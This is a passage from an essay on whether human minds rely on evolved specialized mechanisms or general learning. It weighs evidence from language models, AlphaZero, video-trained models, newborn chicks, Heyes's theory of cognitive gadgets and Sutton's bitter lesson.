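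Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that animals don't learn everything from experience. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs to do so. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate internet documents, which also gives it a good deal of knowledge and ability at the start. Karpathy calls this training "crappy evolution" and the resulting networks ghosts, to distinguish them from animals.

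Patel objected that evolution cannot have stored much knowledge, because DNA holds far too little information to specify every connection in a brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore seems to have supplied mainly a way of learning. Karpathy largely agreed, and said that pretraining gives a network both facts and general methods for solving problems.

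This objection rules out detailed, encyclopedic innate knowledge, but not the mechanisms Cosmides and Tooby propose. A thousand innate rules of a thousand bits each would take up less than 0.02 percent of the genome. Turner raised the harder problem of how genes could connect such rules to concepts a brain learns later.

In the essay *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals and language models. Animals had to survive, so they have strong innate drives for reproduction and status, along with fear, anger and disgust. Language models first learned to imitate human text, and were then shaped by rewards for completing tasks and selection for users' approval. A model can fail at a task without dying. On this account, a model can describe fear well even though nothing in its own history made fear useful to it.

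In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), the psychologist Alison Gopnik and three colleagues go further and deny that large models are best understood as agents. They compare the models to writing, print, libraries and markets. A large model summarizes what people have written, much as a market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly consulting thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers. Gopnik and her colleagues argue that such technologies work only because individual people can investigate the world, revise their beliefs and form new goals, and so produce innovations worth imitating.

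The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a construction that was new to specialists, so the model cannot have copied it. This refutes the simplest version of the evolved-authors objection, that a model can only repeat human solutions. A weaker version still holds, because people supplied the definitions, the earlier theorems, the standards of proof and the question.

### Human preferences in a model's retellings

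Models also seem to pick up preferences from text. Psychologists study which parts of a story people prefer to pass on by having one person retell it to a second, who retells it to a third, as in the game of telephone. People tend to keep gossip, bad news and information about threats, and to lose the rest. Evolutionary psychologists explain this by arguing that such information was useful to human ancestors.

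In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield repeated five of these studies with ChatGPT. They asked the model to shorten the original stories, then to shorten its own versions. Like people, it favored social, negative and threat-related content. It also favored details that fit gender stereotypes or violate what people expect of living things.

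ChatGPT has no predators to avoid and no reputation to protect, so it didn't acquire these preferences for the reasons people are supposed to have acquired them. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that such content is common in its training text. This supports the second step of the objection, since text reflects some of what its authors cared about. ChatGPT's preferences also show that a general learner can acquire a specialized tendency that looks evolved, so a child might learn a preference for bad news from what other people say.

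A simpler explanation is that threats are often important, and a good summary keeps what is important. If a story mentions that a hotel has blue curtains and a gas leak, a summary for a guest should include the gas leak. Post-training on ratings may also have rewarded the model for keeping threats in summaries. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they tested only one model.

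### Languages adapted to their learners

Human minds have shaped the form of text as well as its content. In *Language as Shaped by the Brain* (2008), the psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue that languages have adapted to people much more than people have adapted to languages. Grammar changes over centuries, which is too fast for genes to adapt to its arbitrary details.

Simon Kirby's models show languages coming to fit their learners' biases. He, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith observed the same process in people in an experiment also published in 2008. Volunteers learned made-up words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colors and three kinds of movement. Each volunteer saw the words for about half of the pictures, then had to name all 27, and the answers became the next volunteer's language. The first language was random. After ten rounds the languages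 were easier to learn, at first because many pictures shared one word. When the researchers removed such ambiguous words between rounds, some of the languages developed separate syllables for color, shape and movement. Nobody designed this system deliberately, and the volunteers did not know they were passing a language on.

This weakens Chomsky's argument, because a child's guesses about grammar may be right because earlier children made the same guesses. It also means language models learn from data that generations of human learners have made easier to learn. That only helps a learner whose biases are similar enough to people's, and the experiments with impossible languages have given conflicting results on how similar GPT-2's biases are.

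Success with language is a poor guide to what general learning can do elsewhere, because the way a cup falls, unlike language, does not adapt to the infants who learn from it. A fairer test is what general learners can do with little or no human-generated data.

### Learning games without human examples

AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, is the best-known case. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had begun by studying human games of Go, but in 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the final result. A search then plays out the promising moves, and spends a share *π* of its effort on each one. After the game, whose actual result is *z*, training reduces

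(*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − (the sum over all moves of *π* ln *p*).

The first part improves the forecast. The second makes the network favor the moves the search favored, so the next search starts from better guesses. AlphaZero soon beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 of 100 games and drawing the rest. Sutton was impressed by how patiently AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position.

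AlphaZero learned its strategies without examples from any evolved mind, so the objection doesn't apply to them. People did supply the rules, the reward for winning, and a simulated world in which losing a game does no harm. They also trained a separate network for each game. Within those limits, AlphaZero shows that a general method can discover specialized knowledge that nobody gave it.

### Learning about objects from video

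Video is closer than text to what infants learn from. Five-month-old infants seem to expect a hidden object to go on existing, which is called object permanence. Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists attribute this to core knowledge, a set of innate or early-developing systems for reasoning about things such as objects, numbers and other agents.

To find out whether such knowledge must be built in, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a model from Meta called V-JEPA. During training, a program hides part of a video clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into lists of numbers, called a representation, and another network predicts the representation of the hidden part. Training reduces the difference

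|predicted representation − actual representation|.

The model isn't trying to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves in the wind.

After training, the same difference serves as a measure of surprise. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos, for example one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and one in which it never reappears. The model was right if the impossible video had the higher score. The largest version got 98 percent of pairs right on a test called IntPhys, but only 66 and 62 percent on two others. The following percentages are for a smaller version, compared with networks that had no training:

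| Principle (and test) | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist (IntPhys) | 86 | 51 |
| Objects keep their shape (IntPhys) | 84 | 52 |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 98 | 58 |
| Moving objects keep moving (GRASP) | 62 | 54 |

The trained version was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting when one solid object passed through another or when a collision violated physics. Garrido and colleagues still conclude that general learning can produce an understanding of physics without innate core knowledge. A model trained on only 128 hours of unique video was right more than 70 percent of the time on every principle they considered, but its training repeated that video about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of viewing.

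People's choices about what to film affected the results. The best training videos were tutorials, on cooking for example, in which someone handles objects in front of a camera. Training on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, left the model almost at chance. But the person filming does not decide how a dropped pan falls. The objection therefore has much less force here than it does for text, where people produce the evidence as well as select it.

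Later experiments cast doubt on how much these models understand. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used a harder test, IntPhys 2, with moving cameras and more realistic lighting. The model trained on 128 hours of video scored 54 percent, and a newer one trained on more than a million hours scored 52 percent. People score 96 percent. Su and colleagues also trained a model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three small children, and it scored 50 percent, no better than guessing.

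Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined the successor model, V-JEPA 2, more directly. They hid a moving ball and checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden area was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. One version's prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92 percent of cases just after the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. That version scores 84 percent on IntPhys. They then gave it a little extra training on artificial scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. It learned to predict that the ball would still be in the box, and its IntPhys score rose to 93 percent. But extra training without boxes raised the score just as much, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has object permanence.

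Further training on ordinary video also made some models keep track of a hidden moving ball for more than a second, so the missing expectation can be learned. A nativist could answer that researchers had to know what was missing to find training that worked.

A different design learns more from children's own experience. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children. The model is given one frame and a tenth of a slightly later one, and must work out what has moved to fill in the rest of the later frame. After training, it could judge distances, pick out objects and predict what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. A model trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

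Aw and colleagues wrote a procedure for each ability. To make the model pick out a cup, for example, their program shifts a small patch of the cup in the image and checks which other parts the model predicts will move with it. They suggest that evolution may have wired similar procedures into the brain. They call this "architectural nativism", meaning that the network design, the learning rule and the procedures are innate, while knowledge of particular objects is learned. They did not test object permanence, which would need a longer memory than two frames. The children carrying the camera also affected what it recorded, because it pointed wherever they turned their heads, and what attracts a child's attention may be partly innate.

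### Chicks and networks with the same experience

Newborn chicks allow a more controlled comparison because researchers can control everything a chick has seen. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) noted that machines typically needed thousands to millions of labeled images to learn to recognize objects, whereas a chick needs to see only one object from a limited range of angles.

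*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) directly compares transformers with newborn chicks. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and spent a week alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. Afterwards they could recognize it from angles they had never seen. Researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained transformers on those images. The networks learned to give similar representations to images that were close together in time. They too could then tell the experiment's objects apart from new angles.

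So the apparent gap in 2021 came largely from the kind of images and training the machines had received. The networks had no human text, photographs or videos to copy, but people designed them, chose closeness in time as the learning signal, and used some labeled images to read out what they had learned. The chicks also had a motive to approach the object because they had imprinted on it, while the networks learned only what it looked like.

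Object permanence in chicks is better evidence for nativism. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), researchers raised 16 chicks in chambers with no real solid objects. Even the food was loose grain, because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape. Eight chicks lived in a virtual world where nothing passed behind anything else, but they still looked for a hidden object where it had disappeared. The other eight saw objects disappear in one place and reappear in another thousands of times, and never saw a hidden object behave normally. They also looked for the object where it had disappeared.

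A learner that only predicted the future from the past would have learned that hidden objects jump. The groups of chicks were small and the result may not apply to people, but it is hard to explain without an innate expectation about objects. V-JEPA shows that such an expectation may be partly learnable from ordinary video, although chicks don't learn it that way.

### Models that set their own problems

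Some language models now learn from problems that no person wrote. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. A computer runs the program to check the answer. If the model solves a puzzle in a share *s* of its attempts, its reward for having invented the puzzle is

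1 − *s*, or 0 if it never succeeds.

The model gets a reward of 0.75 for setting a puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts, and no reward for one that it always solves. It therefore learns to set itself puzzles that are difficult but possible. The model became better at programming and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

This is much weaker evidence against the evolved-authors objection than AlphaZero is, because the model had already been pretrained on human text. The researchers also supplied the programming language, the types of puzzle and the formula for the reward. Sutton would object to the synthetic data too. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they call synthetic data "a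 big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any simulator. The model's environment here was a program that runs other programs, which is very simple compared with a forest or a family.

### Children also learn from evolved minds

The objection may also apply to children, who learn from people with evolved motives and concepts, yet hardly anyone concludes that children haven't really learned. Patel put a version of this argument to Sutton, using the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Nobody could work out alone how to do it, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so young hunters have to copy their elders, who copied their own elders.

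Sutton agreed that people pass on skills in this way, but called it a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. He also said that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning. That may be right about imitation in the narrow sense, but other animals also learn from one another. Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear snakes by watching other monkeys, which is safer than learning by being bitten.

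Comparing language models with children is fair when it comes to knowledge. If what a model learned from human text is not evidence of general learning, neither is what a child learned from her parents. But then much of what adults know would come from culture, which is roughly what the Standard Social Science Model claimed. Evolutionary psychologists cannot dismiss language models for learning from human text while assuming that children get their specialized knowledge from their genes.

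But as with Buller's girl and the peaches, the copying has to start with someone, in this case a person who was hungry enough to try hunting seals and discovered that it was worthwhile. Cosmides and Tooby claim that a population of content-free learners could never have produced adaptive behavior with nobody to copy. A language model learns from text written after a long history of such discoveries, so it cannot show what the first learners would have done.

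Unlike a pretrained model, a child also has hunger, pain and affection of her own, which give her an independent standard for rejecting what she is taught. The Taiwanese couples did this when custom required them to desire someone they had grown up with.

Culture also doesn't help explain the abilities of animals that have little of it. Sutton remarked that squirrels don't go to school. A young squirrel has no record of how earlier squirrels solved problems, so any ability it doesn't learn from its own experience, or from the few animals around it, must come from its genes.

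## Cognitive gadgets: specialized mechanisms built by culture

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Cecilia Heyes (2019) argues that culture builds many of the mechanisms that distinguish human minds, which she calls cognitive gadgets. Borrowing an image from Thomas Aquinas, she writes that culture supplies the mills of the mind as well as the grist, meaning the mechanisms as well as the information they process. Reading is one such mechanism. It turns marks on paper into language, and a child who learns it will use it to learn thousands of other things, whereas a child who learns from her elders how to hunt seals gains a skill rather than a new mechanism. Heyes's main examples are imitation, language and mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think and feel.

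The opposite of a gadget is a "cognitive instinct", whose distinctively human features come mainly from genetic selection. Heyes treats the two as ends of a continuum, because genes and experience both contribute to every trait.

Heyes calls this approach cultural evolutionary psychology. Gerrans (2023) points out in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets* that she agrees with Cosmides and Tooby that fluent thinking requires specialized mechanisms. They argue that only genes could have supplied these mechanisms, while Heyes argues that general learning can build them from what other people say and do. She argues partly by elimination. A trait can come to suit its environment through intelligent design, genetic selection or cultural selection. Nobody designed imitation, and she thinks the evidence counts against genetic selection, which leaves cultural selection. This part of her argument therefore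 depends on the strength of her evidence against genetic selection.

### The genetic starter kit

Heyes thinks people inherit much the same mental equipment as chimpanzees, with some modest changes that make them much better at learning from each other, so she is not proposing a blank slate.

One change is in temperament. People tolerate strangers better than other apes do and enjoy social rewards more, which lets children learn from many adults, not just their mothers. Human skulls have become more feminine in shape over the last 200,000 years, which Heyes takes as a sign of lower androgen activity and less aggression.

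Another change is in attention. Newborns follow three dark blobs arranged like a face for longer than the same blobs upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds of similar pitch. Learning can build on these small biases. Between two and four months, babies start to look where another person's eyes have moved. Heyes attributes this to ordinary reinforcement. A face that looks straight at the baby is more likely to bring a reward, and a glance that follows eye contact often leads to something interesting.

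Finally, people probably form associations faster than other apes, learn more of them at once and tie them more readily to particular contexts. Heyes originally added better working memory and self-control to the list, but after reading her critics she found it plausible that these develop through learning too.

A newborn that prefers faces already has some information about faces, so it is not the content-free learner that Cosmides and Tooby called impossible. If Heyes is right, such a learner could still be impossible, but massive modularity would lose much of its support as an account of what people inherit.

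Gadgets are also mostly mechanisms for thinking and communicating. Heyes writes that mechanisms shared with other animals control most human behavior. Her case studies include no culturally built mechanism that could replace hunger, fear or the aversion to incest.

### Reading as the model case

Writing is 5,000 to 6,000 years old, which is too recent for genetic evolution to have produced a mechanism for reading. But skilled readers show the signs that evolutionary psychologists usually cite as evidence of an evolved module. Part of the visual cortex comes to respond especially to written words, and a stroke can leave someone able to write but unable to read their own writing. Genes also affect who has trouble learning to read, although Gerrans notes that the same genes affect other abilities too.

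The mechanism for reading develops from more general ones. A child who can already see shapes and understand speech learns to associate letters with sounds. At first she may know only the regular patterns, so she reads "mint" correctly but pronounces "pint" to rhyme with it. Later she can read irregular words too. Two people can therefore have different versions of the mechanism, and evolution of any kind requires such variation.

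Teachers pass on the mechanism for reading indirectly, by demonstrating, correcting and encouraging until the pupil's mechanism resembles their own. Heyes thinks children inherit other gadgets similarly, through conversation, stories, games and drills with parents, other adults and friends.

Selection then favors some versions over others. Heyes imagines two groups whose members can all imitate, but one group has more people whose version of imitation copies whole-body movements accurately. That group will be better at dancing together, stalking prey and throwing spears. It may attract more members or split into more new groups, and either way the better version spreads. A version's success depends on how many people learn it, not just on how many children its users have.

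Reading is learned, yet it has a specialized brain area, can be selectively impaired by brain damage, and is affected by a heritable disorder. These three kinds of evidence are therefore not enough to prove that an ability is innate. Psychologists have used all three to argue that mindreading is innate, citing autism as the heritable disorder. But the comparison with reading does not show that mindreading is learned. In a commentary published with the précis, the psychologist Ian Apperly points out that reading starts from visible marks, whereas people can think about what a dead or imaginary person believes, so mindreading has no code to teach. He suggests that children need a long apprenticeship in noticing what is relevant, and Heyes accepts that this may matter more than learning the concepts.

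### How children might learn to imitate

Imitation is difficult when people can't see their own movements. A boy who copies the men ahead of him by putting his hands behind his back can see their hands but not his own, so nothing he sees or feels while moving resembles what he saw them do. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copy facial expressions and hand movements, and many psychologists concluded that the solution to this problem must be innate.

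Heyes argues that children solve the problem by association. When a baby smiles and her mother smiles back, the baby sees a smile just as her brain is sending the command to smile. After many repetitions, the sight alone activates the command. Children get similar experience with other actions by looking in mirrors, watching their own hands, and moving in time with other people.

The evidence from newborns has since weakened. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported a large study that followed babies over time, tested 11 gestures and found no imitation of any. Gerrans explains the earlier results by saying that babies stick out their tongues when excited, and that a nearby face with its tongue out excites them. A later analysis of 336 results, cited in Brown's *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, also found no clear evidence of newborn imitation, but could not rule out that flaws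 in the methods had hidden it.

Experiments with adults also fit the associative account. People do not usually imitate robots, but after brief training in which they made the same movement as a robot each time it moved, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. In other experiments, people who watched someone press a sequence of keys could reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions as the demonstrator's, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs. This would be expected if imitation depends on links between the sight of an action and commands to particular parts of the body.

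These experiments are weaker evidence about babies, because experience can change an innate trait too. Heyes accepts that they support her theory only as the best explanation of the results. She also admits misreporting a twin study, which in fact attributed 30 percent of the differences in imitation among two-year-olds to genes. Those genes could affect attention or motivation instead of imitation itself. Her case is still fairly strong, because she describes how the mechanism could develop, while supporters of the rival theory mostly attribute imitation to something innate.

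### Whether mindreading depends on conversation

The usual test of mindreading is whether a child understands false beliefs. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and someone moves the ball to a box. A child who understands that Sally is mistaken says she will look in the basket. Most children pass at about age four.

Heyes argues that children learn to think about beliefs from adults who talk about them. She cites a study of five-year-old twins in which identical twins were no more alike in mindreading than fraternal twins. This suggests that mindreading has low heritability, but so do some traits that are not learned, such as having two feet.

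The deaf people who created Nicaraguan Sign Language provide more informative evidence. Before they met at the school in the 1980s, they had used only gestures they invented themselves, called home sign. The first group learned the new language when it had very few signs for mental states, and a second group learned it when it had more. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that the first group was less likely to pass a false-belief test, despite being ten years older. If people could work out by private reflection that beliefs can be false, the extra ten years should have helped the first group.

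*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* describes deaf Nicaraguan adults who had used only home sign. They failed false-belief tests after a lifetime of watching people interact, although they seemed able to work out what another person could see. Some signers from the first group at the school passed, as did some hearing Spanish speakers who had never been to school. Others in both groups failed, so language alone may not be enough.

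Studies of deaf children support the same conclusion. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that children who learn language late also understand false beliefs late, even when the test uses as few words as possible. However, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes a study of deaf young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted their scores on more advanced tests, such as tests of understanding sarcasm and double bluffs. Poor written language may have lowered some of the scores.

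### False beliefs in infancy

If babies understand false beliefs before they can talk, they cannot have learned this from conversation. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seemed to expect a person to act on a false belief. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, and these babies looked longer when the person did not search where she should have believed the object was. Dozens of studies with infants and toddlers followed, and some researchers reported similar abilities in apes.

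One popular method, called anticipatory looking, records whether a child looks at a place before someone reaches for it, but it has not held up well. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, researchers including two of the original authors showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds. Only about half looked at the right place even when they did not need to consider anyone's beliefs, so the test could not show whether they understood false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that another group of laboratories tested the easier distinction between knowledge and ignorance. The anticipatory looks of 703 adults depended on whether the person in the scene knew where to go, but those of 521 toddlers did not.

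Other methods have given more favorable results. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reported that toddlers judged characters by their intentions, even when a helpful character failed because of a false belief about where a toy was. Carruthers cites several successful replications with other methods, though he doubts that the 2005 result would replicate. He suspects that anticipatory looking fails because toddlers find the scenes dull. The experiments with apes were more exciting; in one, a man with a stick chased someone in a gorilla suit. His explanation may be right, but it could also excuse almost any failed replication.

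Heyes suggests that infants respond to simpler features, such as color and movement. A baby may just associate a person with the place where that person last looked at a toy. Alternatively, a fast early system might track what people have seen, while conversation builds the slower system that adults use to reason about beliefs. She notes that doing a second mental task at the same time disrupts adults' deliberate judgments about beliefs but not their automatic ones, which supports the idea of separate mechanisms. Gerrans acknowledges that explaining each infant experiment with a different simple cue may look ad hoc.

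Carruthers thinks that there is only one system and that three-year-olds fail the spoken test for other reasons. People often say "I think he's in the kitchen" to mean that he is probably there, so a child who hears "Where does Sally think her ball is?" may take it as a question about where the ball probably is. This is a good explanation for three-year-olds' failures, but a poor one for adults' failures on tests that use hardly any words. The Nicaraguan results are strong evidence that mature reasoning about false beliefs depends on language, but they don't settle whether babies start with some simpler understanding of other minds.

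### Grammar that nobody taught

Nicaraguan signers are a problem for Heyes's account of grammar. Her case that language is a gadget rests largely on general sequence learning. People seem to learn artificial and real grammars by the same process, and children with specific language impairment also have difficulties beyond language. She also cites evidence that parents correct grammatical mistakes fairly often and that children use the corrections, contrary to what Chomsky's supporters usually assume. She describes herself as an outsider to language research and doubts that evidence can still settle the dispute.

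Children who use home sign have no grammar to copy. Carruthers reports that their caregivers often pick up the gestures from the child and use them more crudely. The children tell stories and refer to absent things, and some of their systems group gestures into phrases within phrases. At the Nicaraguan school, later pupils added verb agreement and more elaborate phrase structure to the first pupils' shared gestures.

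The starter kit can explain why these children want to communicate. General learning may also explain part of what happened at the school, since the volunteers in Kirby's experiment gave a made-up language more structure as they passed it on. Home sign is harder to explain, because an isolated child has no previous generation to learn from. Every gadget needs inventors, but if phrase structure were a cultural invention like writing, we would not expect isolated children to keep reinventing it. They must bring something to the task themselves, which could be a bias about language or a general tendency to organize actions into parts, as when a cook chops and fries the onions before starting on the eggs.

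Gerrans also asks whether children's surroundings are structured enough to build a language gadget. Reading lessons are designed to teach reading, but nobody designs lessons on how to interpret "He said he did not order either pasta or sushi". Even so, English-speaking and Mandarin-speaking children process such sentences in the same way. Heyes answers that the stimulus is rich, but this has to be shown for each rule. Results from small language models are mixed so far, and are better on reflexives and some islands than on yes/no questions.

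### Whether gadgets could evolve and last

Heyes looked for signs of genetic assimilation, in which natural selection favors genes that make a useful skill easier to learn, until it hardly needs learning at all. She found none, even though we would expect it for a skill as useful as mindreading. She suggests that gadgets stay cultural because the things they deal with change faster than genes can, such as who in the group knows what, or which gestures mark someone as a member.

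Brown doubts that gadgets could change so quickly. She compares a bow and arrow with a human arm. A bowmaker can see how the parts work, try many designs in a lifetime and copy a better one from a neighbor. Arms evolve slowly because mutations are random and most changes to a complicated structure make it worse. A gadget is more like an arm. People cannot see the associations that let them imitate, and they dance for pleasure, so they would hardly notice if a new dance left their children slightly worse at imitating. Adults also cannot take a gadget apart and rebuild it. This makes the absence of genetic assimilation harder to explain, though it does not refute Heyes's theory.

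Culture can also lose things. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 10,000 years ago, and over the following millennia its people lost bone tools, fishing nets and cold-weather clothing. Joseph Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. In each generation the average level of skill changes by

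−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *α* is how far copies typically fall short, *β* is how much they vary, and *N* is the number of learners. If *α* is 7 and *β* is 1, skill rises by about 0.5 per generation among 1,000 people but falls by about 1.8 among 100, because a small group produces fewer lucky improvements.

Carruthers notes that the Tasmanians kept their kinship systems and religious traditions. If imitation and mindreading are gadgets, they must also be easier to pass on than net-making. Heyes says they might be, because a child learns them from many people and gets the same lesson repeatedly. But she says nobody has yet done the research needed to measure how reliable this inheritance is.

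### Language models as learners of gadgets

Like Heyes's child, a language model acquires specialized abilities by applying a general procedure to what people have produced. Chemla and Nefdt think the model's abilities may occupy largely separate parts of its network. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) uses such models as evidence that anyone who learns a language also acquires a "treasure trove of culturally evolved abstractions". *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) proposes using language models to find out which abilities cultural transmission can provide by itself.

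Mindreading may be a cognitive gadget. Gerrans reported in 2023 that GPT-4 passed classic mindreading tests as often as seven-year-olds do. This supports Heyes's claim that language contains enough information for a general learner to work out how people reason about beliefs. The result is weaker evidence about children, because the model's training data probably included many descriptions of the tests.

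But a language model has no starter kit of social motives, such as a preference for faces over other shapes or enjoyment of other people's company. A child's motives affect whom she watches and for how long, and therefore what she learns, whereas a model gets the same text in pretraining whatever it does. The associations that Heyes thinks make imitation possible also require a body and another person who returns the child's expressions, such as a smile.

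Pretraining also lacks a teacher who responds to the learner. When a child reads "pint" to rhyme with "mint", her father can tell which rule she used, explain that this word is an exception, and give her another word to try. In pretraining, the next token corrects every prediction, but nobody chooses the next sentence in response to the model's latest mistake. In post-training, people may rate the model's answers, which is closer to teaching, but a rating shows only how good an answer was.

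## Specialized and general mechanisms compared

Alongside their impossibility claim, Cosmides and Tooby make the weaker argument that a general learner might have kept human ancestors alive but still lost out to something better. A mechanism with one job can be fast and reliable because it makes no compromises with other jobs, whereas "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none". Animals have a heart for pumping blood and a liver for breaking down poisons, rather than one organ that does both moderately well. Vervet monkeys likewise have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, because each predator requires a different escape. Human ancestors had many different problems to solve, so natural selection should have given them many specialized mechanisms. A general mechanism would not be favored for its ability to solve problems that nobody has yet met, because selection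 acts only on situations that occur.

Samuels replies that the word "solution" is ambiguous. The monkeys need three solutions in the sense of three different actions, but a single mechanism could produce all three by consulting three pieces of information, such as "leopard: climb". If "solution" means a mechanism, the argument works only against a general mechanism that treats every problem alike, and the one in Samuels's library model doesn't treat them alike. Samuels also compares the mind to an ordinary computer, which can run a word processor and a game of Tetris without containing a separate machine for each.

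Samuels also mentions a more common objection but doesn't rely on it. Selection can only act on the variants that arise, and biologists rarely know which variants of a mental trait were available or what selection was improving.

The alarm calls therefore don't show how many mechanisms a monkey has. But a monkey has little time to escape an eagle, and a direct link from the call to the escape could easily be faster than a general mechanism that has to look up the right response first. This is a good argument for specialized emergency responses, but a weaker one for decisions that leave time to think, such as where to camp.

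### When generality pays

A specialized mechanism is a good investment if the problem stays the same. Suppose one succeeds 95 percent of the time in situations like those it evolved for but only 10 percent of the time in others, while a general mechanism succeeds 70 percent of the time in both. If *p* is the share of familiar situations, the specialized mechanism does better when

0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) > 0.70,

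which means when *p* is above about 0.71. (The numbers are made up.) In a less predictable world than that, selection would favor the general mechanism.

*The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) argues that human ancestors lived in an unstable environment. European pollen records show dense forest and cold, dry steppe repeatedly replacing each other over the past million years, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. The largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest climate swings. Bird groups with relatively large forebrains more often find food in ways that surprise observers. House sparrows, for example, have learned to set off the sensors that open bus station doors.

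The biologist Bernd Heinrich tested ravens by hanging meat from a perch on long strings. To get the meat, a raven had to pull up some string with its beak, hold it down with a foot, and repeat. Some of the birds did this soon after seeing the problem, without gradual trial and error, combining movements that may each be innate into a new sequence.

The evidence about brain size is indirect, since a larger brain might also hold more specialized mechanisms. Chiappe and MacDonald's better argument is theoretical. They point out that the need to deal with something new can recur in every generation, even if the new thing is different each time. An adaptation for dealing with novelty could therefore evolve even if, as Tooby and Cosmides hold, only recurring conditions can produce a complex adaptation.

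Chiappe and MacDonald accept that a purely general problem-solver could not have evolved, because it would have no problems to solve. In their account, evolved motives supply the problems. A hungry child can cry for a parent, copy another child or make a plan, and learns which of these works by whether the hunger ends. This resembles the design in which one learner has many innate rewards.

To explain how people cope with novelty, Cosmides and Tooby's *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* distinguishes dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which exploits new or temporary conditions. Desert ants and male mice both show dedicated intelligence. After wandering far for food, an ant returns home in a straight line by keeping track of the distances and directions it has traveled. Male mice often kill unrelated pups, but mating starts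 a timer in a male's brain that counts the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups shortly before his own could be born.

Cosmides and Tooby think that people have both specialized and general mechanisms, and that the general ones might have evolved from the specialized ones. They propose that evolution bundled many specialized mechanisms together and added a "scope syntax", a system for keeping track of where and when a piece of information applies. For example, a hunter who learns that the river is low this week should use that fact to plan a crossing tomorrow, but not one next spring.

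Both sides agree that people improvise and that evolved motives guide them, but they disagree about whether improvising needs its own general mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby considered it a deep puzzle how improvisational intelligence was possible, and they rejected the traditional belief that engineers might soon build it. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Scott Aaronson reported in October 2026 includes a new construction and is hard to describe as anything but improvisation. The network that produced it did not start as a set of specialized mechanisms.

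### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform specialized ones, "and by a large margin". The chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In the 1970s, speech recognition programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost a competition to statistical methods that did much more computation. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and cylinders, but now train neural networks.

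According to Sutton, this keeps happening because computation keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but it makes a program more complicated and harder to scale. He thinks engineers should build in only methods for discovering knowledge.

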